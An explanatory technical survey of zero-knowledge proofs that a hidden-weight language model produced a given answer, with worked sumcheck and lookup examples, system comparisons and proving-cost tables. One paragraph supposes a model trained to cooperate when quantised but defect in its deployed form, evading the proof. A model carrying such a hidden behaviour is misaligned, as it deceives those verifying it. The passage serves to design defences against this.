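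*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) carries out this procedure for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. B does the first step only once, because B can reuse the same commitment in every later proof.

### Integers and commitments

The proofs use the same remainder arithmetic as the earlier commitment scheme, on the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. These numbers form a finite field, which doesn't include decimals such as a weight of 0.3718. B therefore chooses a scale S and an integer z, and represents each real number x by an integer q such that x is approximately S(q − z). This conversion is called quantisation. If S is 0.01 and z is 0, then 0.3718 becomes 37, which stands for 0.37. A negative integer such as −37 becomes p − 37, which behaves like −37 in sums and products.

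Multiplication changes the scale. The product of 0.37 and 0.52 becomes 37 × 52 = 1924, which is in ten-thousandths, so B divides by 100 and rounds to 19, losing a little precision each time. Without this step, the numbers would grow from layer to layer until they exceeded p and wrapped around to meaningless remainders.

The earlier commitment scheme handled one binary digit at a time, which would be very cumbersome for billions of weights. A Pedersen commitment handles an entire number at once. To commit to w, B picks a random secret t and publishes the product of g to the power w and h to the power t. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers, so anyone can add committed numbers without knowing them. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, and Qu and colleagues both use a variant called Hyrax, in which the commitment's size grows only with the square root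 of the number of weights. For a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights, the commitment was 11 megabytes.

In the earlier example, the published number 9 could have been a commitment to either 0 or 1. Similarly, almost any commitment probably fits some set of weights that produces the claimed output, so B has to prove that it *knows* such weights, not just that they exist. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) defines this requirement, called knowledge soundness, in terms of a hypothetical observer with full access to the prover's internal workings. If a prover can convince the verifier, this observer must be able to extract the secret from the prover. A real verifier has no such access, so the requirement doesn't conflict with zero knowledge.

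ZKTorch uses a different scheme, KZG, which represents a list of numbers as a polynomial and commits to it with a single short value. KZG's public parameters come from a secret number that nobody may keep, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. A group generates the parameters together in a "ceremony", and the secret is safe if at least one participant is honest. Two rivals could both take part, so that each can trust the parameters by relying on its own honesty.

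### Checking a matrix product in one round

Matrix products account for most of the computation in a language model. Suppose that one layer multiplies an input X by secret weights W to give an output Y:

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| **X, top row** | 1 | 2 |
| **X, bottom row** | 3 | 4 |
| **W, top row** | 5 | 6 |
| **W, bottom row** | 7 | 8 |
| **Y, top row** | 19 | 22 |
| **Y, bottom row** | 43 | 50 |

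The top-left entry of Y, for instance, is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The sumcheck protocol lets the referee check all of Y at once without seeing W.

The protocol starts by turning each matrix into a formula. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The formula X̃(u, k) = 1 + 2u + k then gives the entry of X in row u and column k. For example, X̃(1, 0) is 3, the bottom-left entry. The other two formulas are W̃(k, v) = 5 + 2k + v and Ỹ(u, v) = 19 + 24u + 3v + 4uv. Such a formula is called a multilinear extension, and it also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1. The rule for multiplying matrices still holds for those numbers:

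Ỹ(u, v) = X̃(u, 0) W̃(0, v) + X̃(u, 1) W̃(1, v).

Let p be 1009. In this simplified version, the referee knows X, and B has committed to W and sent Y.

1. The referee picks u and v at random, say 3 and 5, and computes Ỹ(3, 5) = 166.
2. B sends the polynomial g(k) = X̃(3, k) W̃(k, 5) = (7 + k)(10 + 2k) = 70 + 24k + 2k².
3. The referee checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166.
4. The referee picks another random number r, say 4, and computes g(4) = 198.
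5. The referee works out X̃(3, 4) = 11 from the input, and B proves from its commitment that W̃(4, 5) = 18. Since 11 × 18 = 198, the referee accepts.

B can prove the last value because W̃(4, 5) is a weighted sum of the four weights: 12 × 5 − 15 × 6 − 16 × 7 + 20 × 8 = 18. The referee combines the four Pedersen commitments with the same public coefficients to get a commitment to the sum, and B opens only that commitment.

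Suppose B claims that the bottom-right entry of Y is 51. The formula for the claimed output then equals 181 at the point (3, 5), but the honest polynomial's values at 0 and 1 still add up to 166. B therefore has to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 181, such as 70 + 39k + 2k². At r = 4 this polynomial equals 258, but the product of X̃(3, 4) and W̃(4, 5) is still 198, so the referee rejects the proof.

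A false product from B can go undetected in only two ways. The wrong formula for Y may happen to agree with the right one at the random point (u, v). By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, the chance of this is at most 2/p. Otherwise, B must send a false polynomial that happens to agree with the true one at r. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so this chance is also at most 2/p. The total chance is at most 4/p, or about 0.4% when p is 1009. Real systems use primes near 2²⁵⁴, which makes the chance less than 1 in 10⁷⁵.

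These figures assume that B cannot open its commitment to a false value, which in practice is the weaker part of the guarantee. Qu and colleagues estimate that the elliptic curve used for their commitments provides about 100 bits of security, meaning that an attack would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

One round is enough here because each entry of Y is a sum of two products. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 768 products, as in GPT-2, needs ten rounds. When an m × n matrix is multiplied by an n × q matrix, B's work in the sumcheck grows with mn + nq, whereas ordinary multiplication takes mnq steps. Checking a large product can therefore take less work than computing it.

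In a deep network, X is usually the hidden output of an earlier layer, so the referee can't compute X̃(3, 4) herself. B must then prove that X̃(3, 4) = 11 as a claim about that earlier layer. The proof continues layer by layer from the answer back to the prompt, which the referee knows. She checks the remaining claims about weights against the commitment.

### Hiding the values

The simplified protocol is sound, but it leaks information about the weights. The opened value 18 gives the referee one equation in four unknown weights, and four such values from different points would usually reveal them all. The coefficients of g also leak information. Anyone who sees both X and Y in this example can solve for W, so a real proof must also keep the outputs of the inner layers secret.

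B can hide g by adding a random mask. Before the round, B commits to a random polynomial, say s(k) = 100 + 50k + 30k², and announces that s(0) + s(1) = 280. The referee replies with a random multiplier, say 2. B then sends g + 2s, which is 270 + 124k + 62k². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 726, as they should, since 166 + 2 × 280 = 726, but its coefficients no longer reveal g. B must commit to the mask before it learns the multiplier, because otherwise it could choose a mask that cancels an error.

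The final opened value needs protection too. One method adds a random multiple of k(1 − k) to the formula for W. The added term is 0 when k is 0 or 1, so the matrix entries stay the same, but the value at k = 4 becomes random. Chen and colleagues blind some of ZKTorch's polynomials in a similar way, with enough random terms to cover every point that the protocol reveals.

Sun and colleagues prove that their system is zero-knowledge if it uses hiding commitments and a masked sumcheck. Qu and colleagues say that masking can be incorporated into zkGPT, but a particular implementation may not include it. A company with valuable weights should check for masking before it publishes any proofs, since a valid proof without it can still leak information about the weights.

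### Lookup arguments for the other operations

A model also has to round, divide, take square roots and compute exponentials, none of which is a simple sum or product. Comparing two numbers is also awkward in a finite field, because the numbers wrap around. Older systems split values into binary digits and imitated these operations with arithmetic on the digits. According to Qu and colleagues, some earlier methods needed hundreds or thousands of constraints for a single operation.

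Checking an answer is often easier than computing it, so B can supply the result as "advice" and prove that it is correct. For instance, 700 ÷ 9 rounds to 78 because it lies between 77.5 and 78.5. Multiplying everything by 18 gives a test in whole numbers: 1395 ≤ 1400 < 1413. Similarly, the square root of 50 rounds to 7 because 13² ≤ 4 × 50 < 15². In each case, B only has to prove that some hidden numbers lie within a certain range.

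A lookup argument can do this. It proves that every number in a hidden list appears in a public table. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and B's hidden list is 1, 3, 3. B counts how often each table entry occurs in its list, which gives 0, 1, 0 and 2, and commits to these counts. Sun and colleagues then use the identity

1/(x + 1) + 1/(x + 3) + 1/(x + 3) = 0/x + 1/(x + 1) + 0/(x + 2) + 2/(x + 3).

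The referee picks a random x, and B uses a sumcheck to prove that the two sides are equal at that x. If the list had contained a 4, the left side would include 1/(x + 4). No choice of counts could produce that term on the right, so the two sides would differ for almost every x.

The same method works for functions. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Its table contains pairs such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0) and (1, 1). The referee picks a random number α, and B combines each pair (x, y) into the single number x + αy. B then proves that all its combined pairs appear in the table.

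A table that covers every 16-bit input has 65,536 rows, but one that covers every 32-bit input has more than 4 billion. If the function can be computed from pieces of the input, splitting each 32-bit number into two 16-bit pieces reduces this to two tables with 131,072 rows in total. *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also splits numbers into digits, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method with pieces of 5 to 12 bits.

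#### Softmax and normalisation

Softmax is harder because each output depends on a whole row of inputs. Language models use it to set how much attention each earlier token gets. It turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Even a row of 32 16-bit scores has 2⁵¹² possible values, too many to list in a table.

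Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the softmax unchanged, and Sun and colleagues use this to avoid division. B chooses the number so that the exponentials add up to 1. The referee checks only that the sum is 1 within a small tolerance, not how B found the number.

B computes the exponentials digit by digit. For example, e^−2.37 is the product of e^−2, e^−0.3 and e^−0.07, so three tables of ten rows can replace one of 1,000 rows. zkLLM uses five tables of 65,536 rows and treats the exponentials of the three least significant pieces as exactly 1. Sun and colleagues put the total error at about 0.01, similar to the rounding error of the 16-bit arithmetic that large models normally use.

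The tolerance may allow more than one value of the subtracted number to pass the check. If "cooperate" and "defect" have almost the same score, B might be able to choose a rounding that favours "cooperate". The companies could prevent this by requiring "cooperate" to win by more than the largest possible error.

ZKTorch and zkGPT instead subtract the largest score in each row, so that no exponential exceeds 1. They look up the exponentials and then prove the division separately.

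Normalisation layers, which keep values at a steady size, subtract the mean from each value and divide by the standard deviation. zkLLM handles the square root and the division with two lookups, one to scale the number down and one to find the result. zkGPT uses the range test for square roots and combines three roundings into one, but lookups still took more than half of its proving time. *NanoZK* (2026) uses 16-bit tables for softmax, activation functions and a common form of normalisation.

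### Removing the interaction

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the random numbers that the referee sends during the proof with the output of a hash function. B hashes the commitment, the prompt and the claimed output, and uses the result as u and v. After writing down g, B hashes everything again, including g, to get r. If B changes g, r changes unpredictably, so B can't choose g to suit r. The referee recomputes the hashes and makes the same checks as before. The proof is now a file that company A, or anyone else, can check at any time.

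The transform also deals with a dishonest verifier. Sun and colleagues assume that the verifier reports the result honestly, although she may try to learn about the weights. A rival acting as the verifier might choose its "random" numbers to extract information, much as Vera could swap in a third ball. With Fiat–Shamir, the verifier sends nothing during the proof, so it has no numbers to choose.

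The drawback is that a cheating prover can test false proofs in private. In the field with p = 1009, B could keep altering a false proof and hashing it again until the hash gave a value that let the proof pass, which would probably take a few hundred attempts. A large field makes success extremely unlikely. For the step in which ZKTorch merges proofs, Chen and colleagues bound the chance of success by roughly (Q + 1)(d + 1)/p, where Q is the number of hashes the attacker computes and d is the degree of the equations. With d = 2, a prime near 2²⁵⁴ and 2⁸⁰ hashes, the bound is about 2⁻¹⁷².

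Not every proof system can use the transform. Qu and colleagues say that the system by Hao and colleagues can't, and that system also has to exchange gigabytes of data with the verifier. Where the transform applies, programmers must include all the relevant values in the hash. A later section describes what happens when they don't.

### How the main systems differ

Early systems focused on image recognition. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) introduced a sumcheck for convolutions, in which a network slides a small grid of weights across an image. Proving a convolution this way takes asymptotically less work than computing it. The system handled a network with 15 million weights, but it relied on binary digits to prove operations such as ReLU.

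*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) presented the first non-interactive proofs for networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, describes a compiler that translates a model into a circuit for halo2, a general-purpose proof system. Developers can use the compiler for many kinds of model without designing new cryptography, but halo2 was not built for the huge matrix products in language models.

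zkLLM took the opposite approach in the same year. Its sumchecks and lookups work directly on large blocks of numbers, so a graphics processor can handle many of them in parallel. zkGPT, from 2025, runs on ordinary processors and reorganises the work. Because B commits to the rounded intermediate values in advance, the checks for different layers don't have to wait for one another, and zkGPT can prove many of them side by side.

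Chen and colleagues built ZKTorch to combine the breadth of a compiler with the speed of specialised methods. It breaks a model into 20 kinds of basic block, such as addition, matrix multiplication and table lookup, each with its own small protocol. These blocks cover 61 common types of layer. ZKTorch then merges proofs of the same kind. In simplified form, suppose two proofs are valid only if the numbers e₁ and e₂ are both 0. The verifier can instead check that e₁ + γe₂ is 0, for a random γ. If either number isn't 0, the combination will almost certainly not be 0. Merging proofs in pairs, and then merging the results, leaves far less to check.

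| System | Main target | Matrix products | Other operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN (2021) | Image networks | Sumcheck | Binary digits |
| ZKML (2024) | Many kinds of model | General-purpose circuit | Lookup tables |
| zkLLM (2024) | Language models, on graphics processors | Sumcheck | Lookup tables, with a special method for softmax |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, on ordinary processors | Faster sumcheck | Advice, range checks and lookup tables |
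| ZKTorch (2025) | Many kinds of model | A separate protocol for fixed weights | Lookup tables and merged proofs |

Newer systems also build large proofs from smaller ones. *NanoZK* proves each layer separately and links the proofs through commitments. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies recursive proofs (proofs that other proofs are valid) to a version of the DeepSeek language model. The final proof is constant in size, and the method needs no trusted setup.

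For a property condition, the range of architectures a proof system supports matters as well as its speed. If the companies adopt a system that handles only one architecture, they will exclude equally cooperative models with a different design, and the condition will begin to resemble an identity condition.

The proof must also cover the model's input and output. zkGPT's proof starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt's tokens, and ends with the model's output embedding. To prove that the answer is "cooperate", B must also show that the embeddings belong to the agreed prompt and that "cooperate" received the highest score of any possible token. ZKTorch can prove which score is highest by showing that a list in descending order is a rearrangement of the original scores, then taking its first entry. If the answer has several tokens, B must prove the model's choice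 of each one.

### When the proven model differs from the deployed one

Developers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of significant digits for large and small numbers alike. The proofs above apply to a quantised version instead. Qu and colleagues list this as the main limitation of zkGPT and note that most other systems share it. Besides rounding values, zkGPT replaces GeLU, the smooth activation function in GPT-2, with a simpler formula that differs from it by up to 0.012 for inputs between −4 and 4.

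Average performance changes little. The table gives results for zkLLM (Sun and colleagues), zkGPT (Qu and colleagues) and ZKTorch (Chen and colleagues). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For the other measures, higher is better.

| System | Model | Measure | Original | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | OPT-125M | Perplexity on C4 | 26.56 | 26.65 |
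| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | Perplexity on C4 | 6.520 | 6.528 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Perplexity on WikiText2 | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Perplexity on PTB | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| ZKTorch | ResNet-50 (images) | Accuracy | 76.456% | 76.038% |
| ZKTorch | BERT (language) | F1 score | 90.874% | 90.104% |
| ZKTorch | GPT-J (language) | ROUGE-1 | 42.99 | 43.47 |

*NanoZK* reports an even smaller change in perplexity, of less than 0.0001, although its measured proofs cover only small parts of a model.

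These averages are reassuring for a customer who wants roughly the advertised quality, but much less useful to company A, which cares about one answer to one prompt. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by about 0.4 percentage points, so quantisation must have changed the result for at least 4 images in every 1,000. The number may be higher, because quantisation may also have corrected some of the original model's errors. If a model scores "cooperate" only slightly above "defect", rounding could reverse its answer.

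The averages also come from models that nobody designed to exploit the difference. B could try to train a model that cooperates after quantisation but defects in its original form. B could then give a valid proof about the quantised version and send the original to the exchange. The simplest remedy is to require the exchange to run the quantised model, with the same rounding rules and substitute functions as the proof. B's model may lose a little accuracy, but the proof will then apply to the model that is supposed to act.

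### What the verifier learns

After a successful proof, the referee knows that B has weights that match the commitment, and that these weights produce the answer "cooperate" to the agreed prompt when run in the agreed architecture and integer arithmetic. With proper masking, she learns nothing else about the weights, including how B trained them.

However, she knows the architecture. Sun and colleagues assume that it is public because developers often describe it in technical reports. The verifier needs details such as the number of layers, the matrix sizes and the activation function to know which constraints to check. The scales and lookup tables are public too. A company that treats its architecture as a trade secret would therefore reveal secret information even if the proof itself leaked nothing. It could hide some details by using a larger circuit that can run many architectures and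 keeping its own choice secret, but B would then have to prove a larger computation.

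## What proofs cost for models of different sizes

Once company B has committed to its weights, it can prove a one-word answer from a model with hundreds of billions of weights in a few minutes on one graphics processor. Proving everything an agent reads and writes during a long task would take a similar processor anywhere from hours to months.

### Measured costs

Two systems from November 2026 greatly extended the range of models with published proof costs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32.5 billion parameters, on texts of up to 16,384 tokens. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16.2 billion per token, because it is a mixture of experts and each token passes through only a few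 of its many sub-networks.

Unlike FlashProve, Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal the whole model, so B could not safely use the current version for secret weights. Sable's measurements are still useful because they show in detail how the resources needed for a proof grow with model size.

The figures in the table are for one complete proof. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* measured the figures in the GPT-2 Large row using DeepProve, an existing system. The other figures come from the systems' own developers, and the length for zkGPT is an estimate based on the size of its matrices.

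| System | Model and parameters | Input covered | Hardware | Proving time | Peak memory | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | VGG16 (images), 15 million | 1 image | CPU | 88.3 s | – | 341 kB | 0.06 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | about 32 tokens | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | – | – | – |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 16 tokens | CPU, 32 threads | 526 s | – | – | – |
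| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | A100 GPU | 803 s | under 40 GB (GPU) | under 200 kB | – |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 37 GiB (GPU), 101 GiB (host) | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 397.5 s | 72 GiB (GPU), 175 GiB (host) | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | H100 GPU | 223 s | about 260 GB (host) | 18.8 MB per prompt | 17 s |

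To compare systems on different models, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters each token uses. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, FlashProve takes 0.56, and Sable takes between 0.48 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement since 2024, and Sable also avoids the extra computation that zero knowledge requires.

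Some developers publish only a rate per token, which should not be compared with the time for a full pass. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected several such figures:

- DeepProve's developers report up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, and 86 for a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. Both figures are for CPUs.
- The developers of zkAgent report about 0.30 seconds per generated token for GPT-2, on sequences of 512 tokens.
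- Attestable, a start-up, reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB.

According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results and currently limits text to 16,000 tokens. Its rate works out to about 0.6 picoseconds per parameter per token, close to the figures for Sable and FlashProve. That similarity makes the rate plausible, but it is still a company's claim about its own product.

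Even timings of the same program can differ widely. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, with a 183 kB proof that takes 2.36 seconds to verify. Xia and colleagues report 47.8 seconds for the same model with a 2,048-token prompt. The two measurements probably count different stages, since zkLLM's original code starts a new process for each stage of the proof. A less than tenfold difference between two systems may therefore mean little unless one team measured both in the same way.

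### What makes proofs expensive

A prover has to account for every intermediate value in the computation, while ordinary inference can discard most of them as soon as they are used. Sable's 16,384-token proof therefore requires committing to about 600 billion numbers and making 700 billion table lookups.

The arithmetic is also slower. AI processors are built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits, so each multiplication requires many smaller ones. Sable instead uses a 31-bit prime, so its numbers fit into a processor's normal operations, but the proof needs extra checks that no value has exceeded the prime and wrapped around.

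#### Parameters and length

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proofs for 16-token inputs took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, 222 for Medium and 526 for Large. Large has about six times as many parameters as Small, and its proof took five times as long. Increasing the input from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8, because much of the work on a short prompt concerns the weights, and their number doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

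The prover's work grows much faster with length when texts are long, because a language model's attention layers compare each token with every earlier one. A text four times as long needs about sixteen times as many comparisons. Each comparison produces a score that goes through softmax, so the prover has to commit to another probability and look up another exponential. For long texts, these nonlinear operations become a large part of the prover's work.

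Two of Solberg's measurements let us estimate how much proving time attention takes. Sable took 253.1 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens each, and 397.5 seconds to prove one text of 16,384 tokens. Both proofs cover the same number of tokens, so the extra 144.4 seconds should come almost entirely from attention. The long text has four times as many comparisons between tokens as the four short ones combined, so the extra time was spent on three quarters of its comparisons. Attention as a whole therefore takes about 193 seconds, nearly half of the long text's proving time, and everything else takes about 205 seconds.

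#### Commitments and numerical precision

The operation that takes the most time varies between systems. Xia and colleagues timed zkLLM's operations on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. With 1,024 tokens, opening commitments, which means proving particular facts about committed values, took the largest share of the time (35.9%). With 2,048 tokens, that share fell to 25.5%, while recomputing the model in the proof's arithmetic rose to 44.0%. In ZKTorch, making commitments took 56.3% of the time for one block of a model. A chip that speeds up one of these operations may therefore do little to reduce the total time, depending on the system and the length of the text.

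The type of commitment also affects proof size. When Xia and colleagues replaced elliptic-curve commitments with hash-based ones for a single transformer block, the proof grew from less than 1 MB to 6.56 MB, while proving time fell by about a third and verification time by more than half. The two versions used different number fields, so the commitments may not explain the whole difference. But the same trade-off appears in the table, where zkLLM has a small proof and a slow prover, while Sable has a larger proof and a faster prover.

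More precise arithmetic also takes longer to prove. On ordinary text, the integer model that Sable proves picks the same most likely next token as the original Qwen2.5-32B at only 86.3% of positions. Solberg found that storing one set of attention inputs in 12 bits instead of 8 would remove about 37% of the resulting loss in text prediction. This change would increase proving time by an estimated 30% at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384.

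#### Memory

Memory often determines whether a proof is possible at all. In tests by Xia and colleagues on a model with only 270 million parameters, DeepProve's use of ordinary computer memory rose from 60 GB for 64 tokens of input to 260 GB for 1,024. Sable runs out of memory on a 96 GB graphics processor if the text has 32,000 tokens. Moving data between devices took at most 8% of the time wherever Xia and colleagues measured it, so the main problem is memory capacity rather than data transfer.

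Developers can get around memory limits by working through a model in pieces. FlashProve keeps 232 GB of weights in the computer's main memory and sends them to an 80 GB graphics processor in parts (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*). Sable holds the intermediate values of only one layer at a time. It recomputes values when it needs them again, which takes extra time but saves a lot of memory.

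### Which costs proofs can share

The one-off commitment to the weights took 986 seconds for zkLLM's 13-billion-parameter model and 2,324 seconds, or about 39 minutes, for FlashProve's much larger one. This adds negligible time per answer if B proves thousands of answers from the same model, but the commitment may take longer than the proof if B retrains the model daily and proves only one answer a day.

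FlashProve also limits how often B can reuse a commitment, because each use uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. The limit is 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million prompts in batches of 24. This should be enough for the data exchange, though perhaps not for a popular chatbot.

Each proof must still open the commitment to the weights, but the time this takes doesn't grow with the length of the text. In proofs of single fine-tuning steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues found that the opening took about 11.5 seconds for any input from 64 to 2,048 tokens. Several prompts proved in one batch can share this work. For Sable, proving four 4,096-token texts together takes 2.74 times as long as proving one, which lowers the price per text from 6.4 cents to 4.4 cents at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. The saving is limited because a batch of eight such texts doesn't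 fit in the processor's memory.

B can also save work by proving a whole answer at once. Suppose the prompt and the answer have 1,000 tokens each. If B made a separate proof for each new token, and each proof covered all the text before it, the proofs would process about 1.5 million tokens. One proof of the finished text would process 2,000. DeepProve and zkAgent both work this way, but the single proof is larger than each separate proof would be and needs more memory.

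ZKTorch, by Chen and colleagues, merges proofs using a technique called folding. Folding mainly helps the verifier. B must still run the model and do most of the proving work for every block. Recursive proofs have a similar effect. Solberg has built only parts of a first round of recursion for Sable, and estimates that it would add about 10% to the proving time.

Extra hardware reduces the waiting time but not the total amount of work. With a layer-by-layer design like *NanoZK*'s, different machines can prove different layers at the same time. Ten machines might finish in little more than a tenth of the time, but B would pay for all ten. Each machine also needs less memory, which may matter more for a very large model.

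A more drastic way to reduce the work is to check only a random sample of the computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) does this for models running in their normal floating-point arithmetic. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Tightening both thresholds from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Sampling is better suited to a customer who suspects that a service is using a cheaper model than to company A, because changing one token in a long answer could turn cooperation into defection and would probably go unnoticed.

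### Overhead compared with ordinary inference

In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B took 1.86 seconds to process 4,096 tokens, including 16 that it generated. Proving that computation took 92.5 seconds, about 50 times as long. For 16,384 tokens, the proof took 41 times as long as the computation.

These ratios depend on what counts as ordinary inference. A standard serving program using 8-bit floating-point numbers does the same 4,096-token job in about 1.06 seconds, which raises the overhead to nearly 90 times. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses 3.3 billion parameters per token, the measured overhead is only 17 times, mostly because Solberg's program generates text from it unusually slowly. The overhead is 41 times if the comparison includes only the time to process the prompt.

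Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times, but measures it against the time an efficient eight-processor system takes to read the prompt, so the figures for the two systems are not directly comparable. Even so, both suggest that a proof for a large model now has an overhead of somewhere between 40 and 100 times compared with running the model efficiently.

### One decision or a long agent run

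By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token after a 1,024-token text, which is enough for the weak condition if "cooperate" is a single token. The strict condition's two prompts fit in one batch, which would take 223 seconds to prove even if B filled the other 22 places with dummy prompts. The referee could then check each proof in about 17 seconds on a home computer.

If the referee's bit comes at the end of the prompt, the model's calculations for the earlier tokens are the same in both cases, so a purpose-built system could prove them once. This would save little time, since the whole job already takes less than four minutes.

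Long agent runs are much harder to prove. Developers of leading closed models rarely disclose their models' sizes, so a comparison with current agents rests on assumptions. Suppose an agent uses 32 billion to 320 billion parameters per token, and a long task takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens, including instructions, tool results and the agent's own output. Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens from a model with 32.5 billion parameters. The agent's run would be 6 to 61 times as long, and its model would use 1 to 10 times as many parameters per token.

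The gap in proving work is wider than it appears from these numbers, because the work for attention grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 100,000 tokens is 6.1 times as long as Sable's longest, so attention needs about 37 times as many comparisons. Multiplying the 193 seconds for attention by 37 and the 205 seconds for other work by 6.1 gives a total of about 8,400 seconds, or 2.3 hours. The table repeats this calculation for longer runs and larger models, assuming that proving time rises in proportion to the parameters used per token. The calculation for the first row starts from FlashProve's 223-second batch.

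| What B proves | 32 billion parameters per token | 320 billion parameters per token |
|---|---|---|
| A one-token answer to a short prompt | 7 minutes | 74 minutes |
| A run of 100,000 tokens | 2.3 hours | 23 hours |
| A run of 1 million tokens | 8.4 days | 84 days |

Under these assumptions, proving a long run takes 21 to 18,000 times as much work as the longest proof in Sable's tests. At $2.50 an hour, the computing would cost about $6 to $5,000.

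These rough estimates could be too high or too low. They assume somebody solves the memory problem, since no system in the table has proved a text of even 32,000 tokens. The figures for long runs also leave out zero knowledge, which B needs and Sable lacks. On the other hand, some newer models compare each token only with nearby ones in most of their layers, which would remove much of the computation that attention requires.

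Proving takes less time if an agent splits its work into separate contexts. For a million-token task split into ten contexts of 100,000 tokens, the smaller model needs ten proofs of 2.3 hours each, or about a day of computing instead of 8.4 days. Ten machines working in parallel could finish in about 2.3 hours. But B would also have to prove that the agent carried the right notes from one context to the next.

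An inference proof does not show that the agent's tools returned accurate results, however long the run. If a search tool or another company's server returned false information, B could still produce a valid proof of every token its model wrote in response.

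## Proving how a model behaves across many inputs

The one-bit condition needs at most two inference proofs. But if A's agent may add its own message, B has to prove something about an enormous number of prompts. B can prove how its model scores on a random sample of them, which supports a statistical property such as "after a 1, the model answers 'defect' to at most 1 message in 1,000". Or B can look for a mathematical argument that covers every prompt in some set, and prove in zero knowledge that the argument holds for its hidden weights. This would establish a universal property.

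### Proving a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a general system for proving test scores. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no interaction. The procedure is as follows:

1. B converts its model into a circuit and publishes a hash of the weights, along with a key that anyone can use to check proofs.
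2. B runs the model on every test input and records the outputs.
3. B makes an inference proof for each input. Every proof includes the hash, so a verifier can see that they all concern the same weights.
4. B publishes the proofs as a bundle, or adds a further proof that they are all valid and that the outputs give the claimed score.
5. Later, anyone who doubts that B still uses the tested model can challenge B to prove a particular answer under the same hash.

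The choice in step 4 affects what B reveals. A bundle shows every output, which a rival could use to train a copycat model. But it lets auditors look for problems that the test wasn't designed to find, such as face-recognition errors that fall mostly on one group of people. A proof that reveals only the score hides such patterns, and somebody still has to check the scoring code. Some scores are also hard to compute inside a proof. If the test asks a model to write programs, B must prove that the programs ran and gave the right results.

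South and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per proof for an image classifier with 3,600 parameters, but 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) for a language model with 250,000. Newer systems such as FlashProve are far faster.

### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose the condition allows B's model to defect on at most 0.1% of messages. The referee draws 3,000 messages independently from an agreed distribution, and B proves that its model answers "cooperate" to all of them. If the model's true violation rate is p, the chance that n messages include no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when

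p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is very close to 3/n when n is large. For 3,000 messages it is 0.0998%. A model with a violation rate above about 0.1% would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, and statisticians call 0.1% a 95% upper bound on the rate.

At one minute per proof, 3,000 proofs take 50 hours in sequence. At the speed South and colleagues measured for their language model, the proofs would take 97 days. FlashProve could handle them in 125 batches of 24 in just under eight hours. The proofs don't depend on one another, so B can also divide them among several machines.

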